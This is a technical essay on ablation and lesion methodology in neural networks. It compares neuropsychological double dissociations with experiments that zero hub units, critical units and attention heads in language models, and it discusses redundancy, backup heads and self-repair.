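The negative result for large networks also has exceptions. Bullinaria later trained a network on 200 regular and 20 irregular items, and found that a crossover could appear if the irregular items came up about 30 times as often in training. The crossover required a careful balance between frequency and regularity, as well as two kinds of damage, removing hidden units and removing connections. The two kinds evidently didn't reduce the same resource at the same rate, so the result is consistent with the one-resource argument. It is a reason not to compare,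 say, a lesion that zeroes attention heads with one that mean-ablates neurons. Sibley and Kello's *Surface and Phonological Dyslexia* presents two further networks without separate routes for whole words and parts of words. Both reproduced the defining features of a double dissociation in human reading, in which some patients struggle mainly with irregular words and others with invented ones.

Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations when researchers examine enough lesions. Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, argue that the double dissociations in their own single-mechanism network came from the two tails of a bell curve. Most damaged copies of a network do about equally badly on both tasks, but a few do unusually badly on one or the other. A researcher who reports only these extremes will appear to have found two opposite disorders.

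A recent simulation shows that whether damage produces a double dissociation can depend on the criterion used. Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, simplified Plaut's design by connecting 51 letter units directly to 113 units for features of meaning, which were also connected to one another. They trained ten networks on 60 concrete and 20 abstract words, made ten copies of each network, and removed between 10% and 80% of one set of connections at random. When they damaged the connections from letters to meanings, most copies did worse on abstract words, but at every level of damage some did worse on concrete words. Malharin and colleagues count this as a double dissociation because they require only one case of each kind.

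That standard is too weak. It compares the two kinds of word within each damaged copy rather than the effects of the two lesions on the same kind of word, and with 100 copies at each level, a few are likely to show the less common pattern by chance. The average effects are more informative. Damage to the connections among the meaning units caused deficits only for concrete words, while damage to the letter connections mostly affected abstract words, so even this very simple network had developed a division of labour.

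These simulations refute the claim that a double dissociation proves there are separate modules. Davies replies that neuropsychologists rarely made that claim, and that they use double dissociations as other scientists use evidence, to judge which of several theories best explains the observations. In *Finite case series or infinite single-case studies?*, Lambon Ralph, Patterson and Plaut (2011) recommend testing series of patients, so that researchers can check whether the difference between two groups is larger than the variation within each group and whether noise or overall severity could explain it. Such a series is far easier to assemble for a language model than for patients, since researchers can make as many lesions as they can test.

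### Matched controls

In *Stochastic Dynamics of Large-Scale Motif-Embedded Spiking Neuronal Networks*, Jagdev, Bertram and Yu (2026) simulated 1,000 biological neurons that communicate by brief pulses, including a few hubs with far more connections than the rest. They removed the best-connected 7.5% of the excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire. Removing hubs deletes both neurons and an unusually large number of connections, so a single random control can't match both. They therefore used two controls. The first removed the same number of excitatory neurons at random. The second kept every neuron but removed as many connections as the hub lesion had, chosen at random.

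They then measured how the network responded to a brief stimulus and how regular its collective rhythm was (its coherence). The figures are approximate.

| Removed | Peak response (pulses per neuron per second) | Peak coherence (signal-to-noise ratio) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 20 |
| Random neurons | slightly below 50 | 17 |
| Random connections | 38 | 13 |
| Hubs | 10 | 11 |

Removing hubs weakened the response far more than either control did. The result for coherence is less clear. Hub removal differed from the random-neuron control by 6 (17 against 11) but from the random-connection control by only 2, so most of the lost coherence could come from losing that many connections anywhere. Jagdev and colleagues tested only one amount of damage and reported no significance test for these comparisons, so the difference of 2 is weak evidence.

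In a language model, the equivalent of removing random neurons is ablating the same number of random units, preferably in the same layers. Removing random connections has no simple equivalent, because all the MLP neurons in a layer have the same number of weights, so counting weights can't distinguish a hub from any other neuron. A closer match would be to ablate a set of non-hub units that together add as much to the residual stream as the hubs do, even if that takes many more units. If ablating either set has similar effects, the hubs matter mainly because of how much signal they carry.

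To test whether units are specific to a task, it is better to compare them with a set chosen in the same way for another task, with the same number of units and a similar overall effect on the model, than with random units. Random units usually matter less than the targets for every task, so ablating almost any set of influential units will do more damage than ablating random ones. The two sets of units in a double dissociation can serve as each other's controls if ablating them does comparable damage overall.

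### Damage levels, tasks and test items

Testing several levels of damage guards against lesions that are too small or too large, and it allows a more direct test of the one-resource explanation. Researchers can plot accuracy on task A against accuracy on task B for each lesion at each level. If all the lesions reduce one shared resource, every point will lie on the same rising curve, apart from noise. If two lesions produce clearly different curves, one resource can't explain the results. The lesions don't need to contain equal numbers of units, which is helpful when units differ greatly in importance.

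The intact model should not score near the floor or the ceiling on either task. On a test with four options per question, guessing gives 25%, so a model that scores 30% when intact can lose all of the relevant ability and fall by only five points. That small drop could be mistaken for sparing. Near the ceiling, the model may assign the right answer so much more probability than the others that substantial damage leaves its accuracy unchanged. In Bullinaria's networks, for example, an output can move a long way towards the threshold before the answer becomes wrong. Recording the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, as well as its accuracy, would reveal some of this damage.

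Tasks can also differ in how often their material appeared in training. In a 1993 simulation by Virginia Marchman, irregular past-tense verbs survived damage better than regular ones, the reverse of the usual result. Bullinaria attributes this to the irregular verbs having appeared up to 15 times as often in training. A damaged language model may likewise lose some facts because they were rare in its training data and keep more common ones, even if both kinds seem equally difficult to a person.

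The questions used to select units should differ from those used to test the lesion. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will score highly because they matter for the particular names or numbers in the selection questions. Ablating them will harm performance on those questions more than on others, so the result may look like a deficit in the whole task. New questions of the same kind remove this bias. Testing the model on other tasks that should require the same ability, as Han and colleagues did, also shows whether the deficit extends beyond one format.

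Researchers also need a general measure of the model's condition. A common choice is perplexity, which reflects how well the model predicts ordinary text. A perplexity of 8 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 8 equally likely tokens. If an ablation raises perplexity from 8 to 9, the model still broadly works, but if perplexity rises to 800, the model has collapsed. But perplexity depends more on some abilities than others. Nearly every sentence requires grammar and very few require arithmetic, so a lesion that selectively damaged grammar would raise perplexity much more than one that selectively damaged arithmetic. Requiring two such lesions to raise perplexity equally could hide a real difference between them.

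### Many candidate lesions

Automated methods can propose hundreds of groups of units to ablate, which makes the bell-curve problem much worse. Suppose a researcher tests 200 groups on two tasks with 100 questions each, and the model's true accuracy after every ablation is 80% on both. The difference between the two scores will have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points by chance alone. Among 200 groups, the largest difference in each direction will typically be about 15 points. One lesion might appear to leave the model with 72% on task A and 88% on task B, and another with the reverse, producing a perfect crossover even though none of the lesions is selective.

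The simplest remedy is to choose the most promising groups on one set of questions and test them again on another, where differences due to chance should mostly vanish. Alternatively, the researcher can use a stricter threshold for significance. Dividing the usual 5% by 200 gives 0.025% for each group. Reporting how many candidates were examined also helps. Lambon Ralph and colleagues describe a study in which researchers screened 50 people with Broca's aphasia for an unusual advantage with irregular verbs and found 10 who had it. The researchers reported both numbers partly to make clear that the pattern was not typical of such patients.

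Methods for studying single patients suggest a further test. For a dissociation, Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray (2003), in *Wanted*, require a statistically significant difference between a patient's scores on the two tasks, judged against healthy people. In simulations, their criteria rarely identified a dissociation in a healthy person. For a language model, the comparison group could be several hundred matched random lesions. A targeted lesion would count as selective only if it produced a larger difference between the tasks than almost all the random lesions did. If the researcher picked the targeted lesion because it produced the largest difference of 200 candidates, the fair comparison is with the largest difference from each of many sets of 200 random lesions.

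## Highly connected units and what their removal does

The hub hypothesis predicts that removing a language model's best-connected units will impair many abilities at once. Zheng and colleagues identify these units by correlating their activity with that of other units, a method borrowed from brain imaging.

### Building the graph

Zheng and colleagues gave each model texts of 256 to 1,024 tokens and recorded the value of every residual dimension in one layer at each token. For each pair of dimensions *i* and *j*, they then computed the Pearson correlation:

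*r*ᵢⱼ = Σₖ (*x*ᵢₖ − *x̄*ᵢ)(*x*ⱼₖ − *x̄*ⱼ) / √[Σₖ (*x*ᵢₖ − *x̄*ᵢ)² × Σₖ (*x*ⱼₖ − *x̄*ⱼ)²]

Here *x*ᵢₖ is the value of dimension *i* at token *k*, and *x̄*ᵢ is its average over the text. The correlation is 1 if the two dimensions move together perfectly, −1 if they move in exactly opposite ways, and 0 if they have no linear relation.

He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, applied the method to models that also take images. They define a unit's degree as the sum of the absolute values of its correlations with all other units. In this invented example, four units respond to a text of four tokens:

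| Unit | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Unit A has a correlation of 1 with B, −1 with C and 0 with D, so its degree is 2. B's values are ten times as large, but it has the same degree because correlation ignores scale. The graph covers one layer at a time, so it doesn't show which units pass information to later layers.

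Zheng and colleagues found that simple statistical models could explain 85% to 91% of the variation in perplexity between texts from the graph alone, compared with 39% to 43% from the activations themselves, in three small language models. The comparison favours the graph because a layer with 768 dimensions has about 295,000 distinct correlations. The graph still explained more than 60% when the researchers kept only the strongest 1% of links, or about 2,900.

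### Degree and participation

A unit's degree doesn't show where its links go. To find out, researchers divide the graph into modules, which are groups of nodes with many links to one another and few to the rest. They then calculate each node's participation coefficient:

*P* = 1 − Σₛ (*k*ₛ / *k*)²

Here *k* is the node's total number of links and *k*ₛ is the number that go to module *s*. In a weighted graph, sums of link strengths replace the counts.

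| Links to modules 1, 2 and 3 | Degree | Participation coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4 | 12 | 1 − 3 × (4/12)² ≈ 0.67 |
| 10, 1, 1 | 12 | ≈ 0.29 |
| 12, 0, 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 3 | ≈ 0.67 |

A connector hub needs both a high degree and high participation. The first and third units have the same degree, but the first is a connector hub and the third, which has lower participation, is a provincial (local) hub. The last unit has the same participation as the first but is not a connector hub because it has only a quarter as many links.

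Degree can also mislead in a correlation graph because it depends on module size. If 500 units follow the same signal, each will have 499 strong links. These units would rank highest by degree even though the model could probably lose any one of them without harm.

In the brain, degree and participation overlap. Crossley, Mechelli and colleagues (2014), in *The hubs of the human connectome are generally implicated in the anatomy of brain disorders*, mapped the physical connections among 401 regions in healthy people. The two measures shared about 34% of their variance. The best-connected 5% of regions had participation coefficients between 0.63 and 0.75, where the maximum with five modules was 0.8. Most of the brain's best-connected regions are therefore also connectors, at least by this method, so we can't tell from damage to them which property matters.

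### Lesions to hubs in the brain

Crossley and colleagues also combined 392 imaging studies of 26 brain disorders, covering 9,874 patients, and found that the damage tends to occur in hubs. Hubs use a lot of energy, which may make them more vulnerable to disease, so this finding doesn't show that hub damage causes wider deficits than other damage.

*Network measures predict neuropsychological outcome after brain injury* (Warren et al., 2014) compared two kinds of hub in 30 patients with localised brain damage. In 19 patients, the damage was at one of six "target" locations with high participation and high "system density", meaning that several functional systems lie close together. In the other 11, it was at one of two "control" locations with high degree. Patients with damage to target locations had severe deficits across many abilities, while the others had narrower deficits. The target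 group did significantly worse in seven of nine domains, all except perception and emotional functions, according to the University of Iowa's *Research may help inform prognosis and rehabilitation efforts*.

This is the best evidence that participation predicts broad deficits better than degree does, but it doesn't isolate participation. A brain lesion destroys a patch of neighbouring tissue, so where several systems lie side by side, it will damage several of them even if none of the lost tissue connected them. High system density alone could therefore explain the broad deficits. With only two control locations, some other peculiarity of those locations could also explain the narrower deficits. Researchers can avoid the first problem in a language model because they can zero any set of units without touching the others.

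Two other studies measured how lesions change the brain's network rather than what patients can do. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2017), in *Brain hubs in lesion models*, used the location of 96 patients' lesions to predict properties of their brain networks. The regions that contributed most to the predictions included both connector and local hubs. The posterior cingulate cortex and precuneus, which are usually among the regions with the highest degree, did not contribute significantly. However, the correlation between predicted and actual values was only 0.22 to 0.27, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

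In simulations, deleting connector hubs makes a brain network more modular, because the modules lose their links to one another. Earlier researchers had found the reverse in patients. To examine this conflict, Tao and Rapp (2021), in *Investigating the network consequences of focal brain lesions*, compared the networks of 25 people who had had strokes, on average more than six years earlier, with healthy networks from which they had deleted the same regions by computer. They attribute the differences they found to reorganisation of the surviving brain.

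Ablation in a language model is much more like the computer deletion than a stroke, because the remaining weights don't change. Some of the broad deficits in patients with hub damage may come from the brain reorganising after the injury, so they needn't appear in a model. But a model also has no chance to recover, which could make its deficits worse.

### Zeroing highly connected dimensions

Before removing any hubs, Zheng and colleagues checked whether the same dimensions are hubs for every text. For each of two small Qwen2.5 models, they averaged the graphs over a large collection of web texts and listed the 50 dimensions with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of the 50 were hubs in every individual text. If hubs were chosen at random for each text, a given dimension in the smaller model, which has 896 per layer, would be in the top 50 for only about 6% of texts.

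They then zeroed 1% of the dimensions in a middle layer of five Qwen2.5 models, which meant about 9 dimensions in the smallest model and 51 in the largest. They tested the models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Zeroing random dimensions in the same layer lowered accuracy by less than 1%, and zeroing the most active ones lowered it by at least 20%. Zeroing those with the highest degree did more damage in every model:

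| Model size (parameters) | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in MMLU accuracy | 45.4% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 66.6% | 69.8% |

These drops are almost certainly relative, not in percentage points. The intact models score from roughly 47% (the smallest) to 80% (the largest) on MMLU. Relative drops would leave these two at about 26% and 24%, and the other three models would also end up near the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Drops in percentage points would leave the smallest and largest at about 2% and 10%.

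All five models probably fell to the level of guessing, and the larger ones started from higher scores. The increase from 45.4% to 69.8% therefore doesn't show that larger models depend more on their hubs.

Removing hubs still does far more damage than removing random dimensions matched in number and layer. This shows that high-degree dimensions matter much more than typical ones, but not what they do. A model at chance on MMLU may have lost its knowledge, its ability to understand the question or its ability to answer in the required format. One broad benchmark can't distinguish these losses or reveal a dissociation. These units are also residual-stream dimensions, and zeroing the same percentage of MLP neurons might do much less damage.

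Zheng and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, zeroing the lowest-degree dimensions in a middle layer of the two smallest models. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, removing 10% lowered accuracy by 2.86%, and removing 25% lowered it by 11.73%. Both models stayed above chance until about half the dimensions were gone. When they chose 25% of the units with WANDA, an established method for shrinking models, the larger model's accuracy fell to 30%, compared with more than 51% when they chose by degree. Low-degree dimensions are therefore much less important individually than high-degree ones, but the model needs many of them.

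One result suggests that some dimensions may specialise by subject. Zheng and colleagues set single dimensions of the smallest model to fixed values between −2 and 2 and counted how many of its answers changed. Setting one dimension in layer 12 this way changed 3.57 times as many answers in science, technology, engineering and mathematics as in the social sciences. They call the finding preliminary. They picked this dimension from a sweep across many, so chance may have exaggerated its selectivity, and a changed answer isn't necessarily wrong.

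He, Zhuo and colleagues obtained similar results for models that answer questions about images. They zeroed 1% of the dimensions in one layer of InternVL3-1B and of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Zeroing high-degree dimensions again did more damage than zeroing the most active ones. Raising or lowering the value of even one hub in InternVL3-1B impaired both counting and colour recognition. They also replaced one of two strongly correlated dimensions. Using a copy of the other dimension did little harm, while using a sign-reversed copy did the most, more than random values did. The models therefore seem to depend on how the two dimensions vary together, although this test covered only the most strongly correlated pair in each model.

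### Three units that collapse a large model

Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for the smallest set of units whose removal destroys a model's language ability. They added random noise to the model's input 100 times and ranked units by how much their activations changed on average. Then they zeroed one more unit at a time, starting from the top of the ranking, until perplexity had risen at least tenfold. They didn't measure connectivity, so these units are hubs only in the sense that every ability seems to depend on them.

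Removing between 3 and 45 units was enough to severely damage each of 21 language models. Qwen2.5-72B needed only three, after which its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 10.23 to about 22,400 and it answered simple questions with strings of symbols. The paper's headline figure, a rise of 20 orders of magnitude, comes from the much smaller Gemma-7B, whose perplexity went from 9.98 to about 6 × 10²¹. Guessing evenly among Gemma-7B's roughly 256,000 tokens would give a perplexity of 256,000. The damaged model did far worse because it gave almost no probability to the correct tokens.

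Most of the critical units lie in the first or last few layers, in the output of the MLP's down-projection, which converts the MLP's intermediate numbers into an update to the residual stream. Zeroing one unit therefore removes one number from one layer's update. Qin and colleagues describe the three units in Qwen2.5-72B as three out of 1.1 billion neurons, which exaggerates how rare they are. The model has about 3 million units, with 29,568 MLP neurons and 8,192 residual dimensions in each of its 80 layers.

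The critical units, like Zheng and colleagues' hubs, don't depend on the text. In one 70-billion-parameter model, the method found the same three units with each of 16 texts in five languages. Removing the same units collapsed both the instruction-trained version of Qwen2.5-72B and the version without that training.

In three models of about 70 billion parameters, removing the critical units lowered scores to zero on seven benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Guessing would score about 25% on one of these tests, so a zero there means the model no longer gave usable answers. The zeros therefore reflect a general collapse and are not evidence of seven separate losses.

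Qin and colleagues then tested every subset of the four critical units in two small Llama models. The table shows the range of perplexities for subsets of each size.

| Critical units zeroed | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 13.5 |
| One | 18.1–18.5 | 13.4–13.7 |
| Two | 19.0–19.7 | 13.9–14.2 |
| Three | 22.7–24.9 | 15.4–30.2 |
| All four | 1,585,571 | 386,563 |

The table fits redundancy better than the tightly coupled circuit that Qin and colleagues suggest, in which each unit depends on the others. If each unit needed the other three, removing one would disable them all, but the models still worked reasonably well with any one of the four. Removing the critical units one at a time would have hidden their importance, as with the six neurons that affect the word after "an" in Llama-3.1-8B.

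### Damage to vision and damage to language

Selective damage is more likely to be found in models that describe images, because they have separate parts for vision and language. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) studied two such models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP. In each, a vision encoder converts the image into numbers, and a connecting module passes them to a language model with about 7 billion parameters, which writes the description.

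The researchers zeroed more and more units until the model failed. They measured perplexity and the CLIP score, which estimates how well a text matches an image. A description with a CLIP score below about 22 fits the image no better than a random caption would. The table gives the range of results for LLaVA across ten kinds of object.

| Damaged part | Units zeroed | Perplexity | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
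| None | 0 | 2.1–3.3 | 28–32 |
| Vision encoder | 17,500–30,000 | 3.4–8.9 | 19–22 |
| Language model | 4 | 10,800–22,100 | 19–21 |

Damage to the vision encoder had little or no effect on perplexity, while damage to the language model ruined both measures. The difference in lesion size doesn't undermine the first result, since the visual lesions were far larger. This is a single dissociation, and the model's design makes it unsurprising. The vision encoder passes information about the image to the language model, which writes the text. The language model can therefore still write fluently without good visual information, but the vision encoder can't produce a description without the language model. The other half of a double dissociation would be hard to obtain with a test that requires a written description.

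The method also favoured finding joint failure after language damage, because Lu and colleagues counted a language-model lesion as a complete collapse only when perplexity had jumped tenfold in one step and the CLIP score was below 22. Smaller language lesions had an effect much like that of visual damage. Zeroing up to four units in another part of LLaVA's MLPs lowered the CLIP score on pictures of cars from 31 to 21, while perplexity remained stable. The descriptions contained meaningless words, which is a problem of expression rather than sight. A low CLIP score with stable perplexity is therefore not enough to show that a lesion is visual, and someone also has to read the output.

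InstructBLIP's language model was much more robust than LLaVA's, collapsing only after Lu and colleagues had zeroed between 1,000 and 14,400 units of the same kind. They ranked units by activation alone in LLaVA but by activation and gradient in InstructBLIP, so the ranking method may explain part of the difference.

### Connections or extreme values?

High-degree dimensions may just be the ones with extreme values, which might explain the importance of all these hubs more simply than their connections do. Qin and colleagues cite earlier research on "massive activations", a small number of very large values that persist at fixed positions across layers, and on "super weights", single weights in the down-projection whose removal can badly damage a model.

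An extreme value can make a dimension look well connected. Suppose a text has 256 tokens and all dimensions vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, except at the first token, where one dimension jumps by 100 and the others by 5. Any two of the other dimensions will then have a correlation of about 0.09, but the extreme dimension will have a correlation of about 0.29 with each of them. Because of that one token, its degree will be more than three times theirs.

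Zeroing such a dimension can also do great damage regardless of its connections. Before each attention or MLP step, many transformers divide the residual stream by its root mean square, a measure of its overall size. If 4,095 dimensions have a size of 1 and one has a size of 1,000, the root mean square is about 16, and the ordinary dimensions shrink to about 0.06. Zeroing the extreme dimension returns the ordinary ones to about 1, 16 times the size that later layers normally receive. Reversing its sign leaves the ordinary ones at 0.06.

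One of Qin and colleagues' experiments fits this explanation well. They multiplied the seven critical units of Llama-3.3-70B by different factors:

| Factor | 1 (intact) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 5.5 | 6.1 | 2,194 | 3,850,230 | 25.8 | 1,296 |

Reversing the sign of these units did far less harm than setting them to zero, so the model seems to depend on the units having large values. If they mainly carried information in their exact values, the wrong sign should have been at least as harmful as no signal.

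Qin and colleagues reject the idea that the critical units are outliers of scale, because the collapse was the same at 16-, 32- and 64-bit precision. This rules out rounding errors but not outliers, since an extreme value is extreme at any precision. They also report that the normalisation values in every layer changed by exactly zero. This would contradict the explanation above, but it is hard to believe when the model's output has changed completely.

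Extremely large activations probably explain why some units are critical, but the evidence doesn't support treating every critical unit as an extreme activation. When the researchers zeroed the 1,000 most active units in each of three 70-billion-parameter models, perplexity rose only modestly. If the critical units were the most active ones, those models should have collapsed. In LLaVA, by contrast, Lu and colleagues found the critical units by ranking units on activation alone.

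For hubs defined by degree, the best evidence against explaining the damage by high activation alone is that ranking dimensions by degree and by activation gives different lists. He, Zhuo and colleagues found that the high-degree dimensions recurred more consistently across inputs than the most active ones, and in both their study and Zheng and colleagues', removing the high-degree dimensions did more damage. The two lists could still share a few extreme dimensions that cause much of the harm. An activation ranking that puts the largest positive values first would also miss dimensions with extreme negative values.

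Researchers could test this more directly by leaving all dimensions with extreme values out of the high-degree set and ablating the rest. They could also recompute the graph without the tokens at which the extreme values occur. Finally, they could replace each hub with its average value at the same token position instead of with zero, which would preserve a large value that always appears at the first token. If the model still failed in all three tests, its dependence on hubs would be much harder to explain by the size of their values.

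### Ranking units by participation

None of these four language-model studies chose which units to remove by their participation, so the results can't distinguish the effects of removing connector hubs from those of removing local hubs. That distinction mattered in Warren and colleagues' patients. Zheng and colleagues say they haven't yet studied whether their graphs are modular.

If the graphs have modules, a researcher could compare sets of units with the same degree but different participation. If the finding in patients carries over, removing the high-participation set should impair most tasks, and removing local hubs should impair fewer. Removing local hubs from two different modules might produce a double dissociation, but only if the modules correspond to abilities. A correlation graph could instead group units by other properties, such as whether they respond to punctuation or to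 a token's position in the text.

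## Why removing one unit at a time misses functions

Removing a single unit can appear harmless because the test covers so many tasks that a loss on one barely changes the average score, or because other units make up for the missing one. Researchers encountered both problems in image networks before they studied language models.

### An early dispute over image networks

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether units that respond mainly to one class of image are especially important. They compared a unit's average activity on the class that excites it most, μ₁, with its average activity on all the other classes, μ₂:

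selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit whose activation averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8, and a unit that responds equally to every class has a selectivity of 0. Morcos and colleagues set units to zero one at a time and measured how much the network's error grew. In networks that read handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks that classify small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. They concluded that a network may not need its selective units to perform well.

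*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) reports the same kind of test but measures accuracy on each class separately. The network sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place. Removing one unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and accuracy on bedrooms by 15. A loss of 23 points in one class out of 365 lowers the overall figure by only about 0.06 points.

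In the same layer, for more than half the units, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest of 365 class losses will be large partly by chance. But a 10-point loss means 20 fewer correct answers on a class's 200 test images, and in the examples Zhou and colleagues show, the classes that lost the most accuracy closely match what the removed unit responds to.

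The two results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing selective units reduced overall accuracy less than removing other units did, but it reduced accuracy on particular classes more. A broad benchmark could hide a similar loss in a language model. If a model scored 80% on each of 57 equally large subjects and then fell to chance (25%) on one of them, its average would drop by about one percentage point.

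Other units may compensate for the one removed, and testing classes separately doesn't solve this problem. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) suggests that reliance on single-unit ablation may explain why studies of selectivity disagreed. It cites work by Amjad and colleagues, who reproduced the original result when they removed units one at a time but found signs that selectivity was useful when they removed many together. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) adds that ablation can't show whether a network could have learned the task without a unit, because it tests a network that learned with the unit in place.

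### Redundancy and cooperation in two-unit networks

In a hypothetical network with two units, the network's output is 1 when it does a task perfectly and 0 when it fails. The table shows three ways the units could jointly contribute to the task.

| Network | Output with one unit | Cost of removing one | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of each | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either unit suffices | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
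| Each unit adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both units are necessary | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | +1 |

If either of two units is enough to perform a function, removing just one leaves performance unchanged, and a researcher who only removes units one at a time will conclude that neither matters. If the function needs both units, removing either one eliminates it. With full performance scored as 1, the two separate losses then add up to 2, even though the most that can be lost is 1.

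The Shapley value, from game theory, divides the output fairly between the units. A unit's share is the average rise in output when it is added, taken over every possible order of adding the units, starting from none. If either of two units is enough to produce an output of 1, a unit adds 1 when it comes first and 0 when it comes second. If both are needed, it adds 0 when it comes first and 1 when it comes second. The average is 0.5 in both cases, so the Shapley value shows that the units matter but not whether either is enough or both are needed.

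The interaction term does distinguish the cases. If *V* is the output with a given set of units working, the term is

*V*(both) − *V*(unit 1) − *V*(unit 2) + *V*(neither)

This gives 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 when either unit suffices and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 when both are necessary. A negative value indicates redundancy, and a positive value indicates cooperation, or synergy. Some papers calculate the term from the damage instead of the output, which reverses the sign.

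Redundancy can hide a double dissociation when units are removed one at a time. Suppose that task A requires unit 1 or unit 2, task B requires unit 3 or unit 4, and both tasks require unit 5, a hub. Removing unit 5 makes both tasks fail, but removing any other single unit has no effect, so the other four seem to do nothing. Of the ten possible pairs, removing any of the four that include the hub makes both tasks fail, and removing any of another four, such as units 1 and 3, has no effect. The dissociation appears only with the remaining two pairs, since removing units 1 and 2 abolishes only task A and removing units 3 and 4 abolishes only task B.

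### Groups that outweigh their members

Trained models often resemble the first two rows of the table. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines how models answer questions about images that conflict with general knowledge, such as a photograph of a blue banana. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads favour the answer from general knowledge. Removing all of them changed some of the model's answers, and in 85.5% of those cases, no single head's removal would have changed the answer. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60% of the group's effect.

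These heads needn't duplicate one another. Removing single heads still reduced the favoured answer's lead by between 0.2 and 1.7 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities). Suppose the lead is 3 logits and each of 21 heads contributes 0.2. Removing one head leaves a lead of 2.8 and the same answer, while removing all of them puts that answer 1.2 logits behind. The heads' contributions add up, as in the middle row of the table, and a measure finer than whether the answer is right, such as the size of the lead, would detect every head.

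*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports a similar contrast for induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern by finding the current token's earlier occurrence and attending to what followed it. Removing the five strongest induction heads reduced the benefit that GPT-2 medium gets from repetition in a text by only 4.7%, and the benefit for GPT-2 large by 3.6%. In Pythia-2.8B, removing the whole community of 443 heads that includes the induction heads reduced the benefit by 97.1%, while removing the same number of other heads reduced it by 2.9%. But the community contains more than half of the heads in each of 17 layers, so no separate control set can have the same number of heads in every layer. With a group that large, it is hard to tell whether the effect comes from the specific heads removed or from the layers they are in.

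### Compensation by later layers

Redundant units may all be active in the intact model, while a backup contributes little until something else fails. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found this kind of compensation in Chinchilla 7B using 1,209 factual prompts. They ablated one layer's attention output at a time and compared the direct and total effects. The direct effect is the change in the predicted token's logit if every other component keeps its original output. The total effect also includes the response of later layers.

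When a layer in the middle of the network was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. If the layer had directly added 1.0 to the logit, removing it would lower the logit by only about 0.3. Later attention layers made up part of the loss by contributing more than before. Late MLPs, which normally reduce the leading token's logit, made up the rest by reducing it less.

Earlier researchers suspected dropout, a training method that disables random units at each step. Morcos and colleagues noted that a network can become robust to dropout by copying information to several units. But Chinchilla 7B was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

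The best-known backups are in GPT-2 small. When the model completes the sentences about Mary and John, three "name-mover" heads copy the right name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three reduced the right name's lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, because eight backup heads increased their combined contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

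Gong and colleagues also prove that scores calculated on the intact model can miss a backup. A fully dormant backup can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when removed alone as an irrelevant unit. Attribution scores use only this information, so they can't distinguish the two. They propose removing the main units first, then measuring the effect of removing each remaining unit and checking which effects are larger than in the intact model.

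This method ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time in GPT-2 small, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. When researchers first removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular. The evidence beyond this case is weaker, with an average rank correlation of only 0.12 between the method's scores and the measured repair across four kinds of head. The method also requires researchers to know which main units to remove.

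### What self-repair consists of

Some compensation comes from components other than backups. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in several model families on ordinary text. Later components often compensated, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded what the ablation had removed, and the prediction improved.

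Part of the cause is simple arithmetic. Before producing its output, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size, *S*. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, *S*′, and everything that remains grows. Rushing and Nanda derive the resulting change in the correct token's logit:

change = (*S*/*S*′ − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S*′) × change in the head's direct effect

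Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributed 0.5, and *S*/*S*′ is 1.02. Rescaling adds 0.30 to the original logit and losing the head subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21, even though no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this rescaling offsets 30% of a head's direct effect. The rescaling can be especially strong with zero ablation, which is another reason to be cautious about that method.

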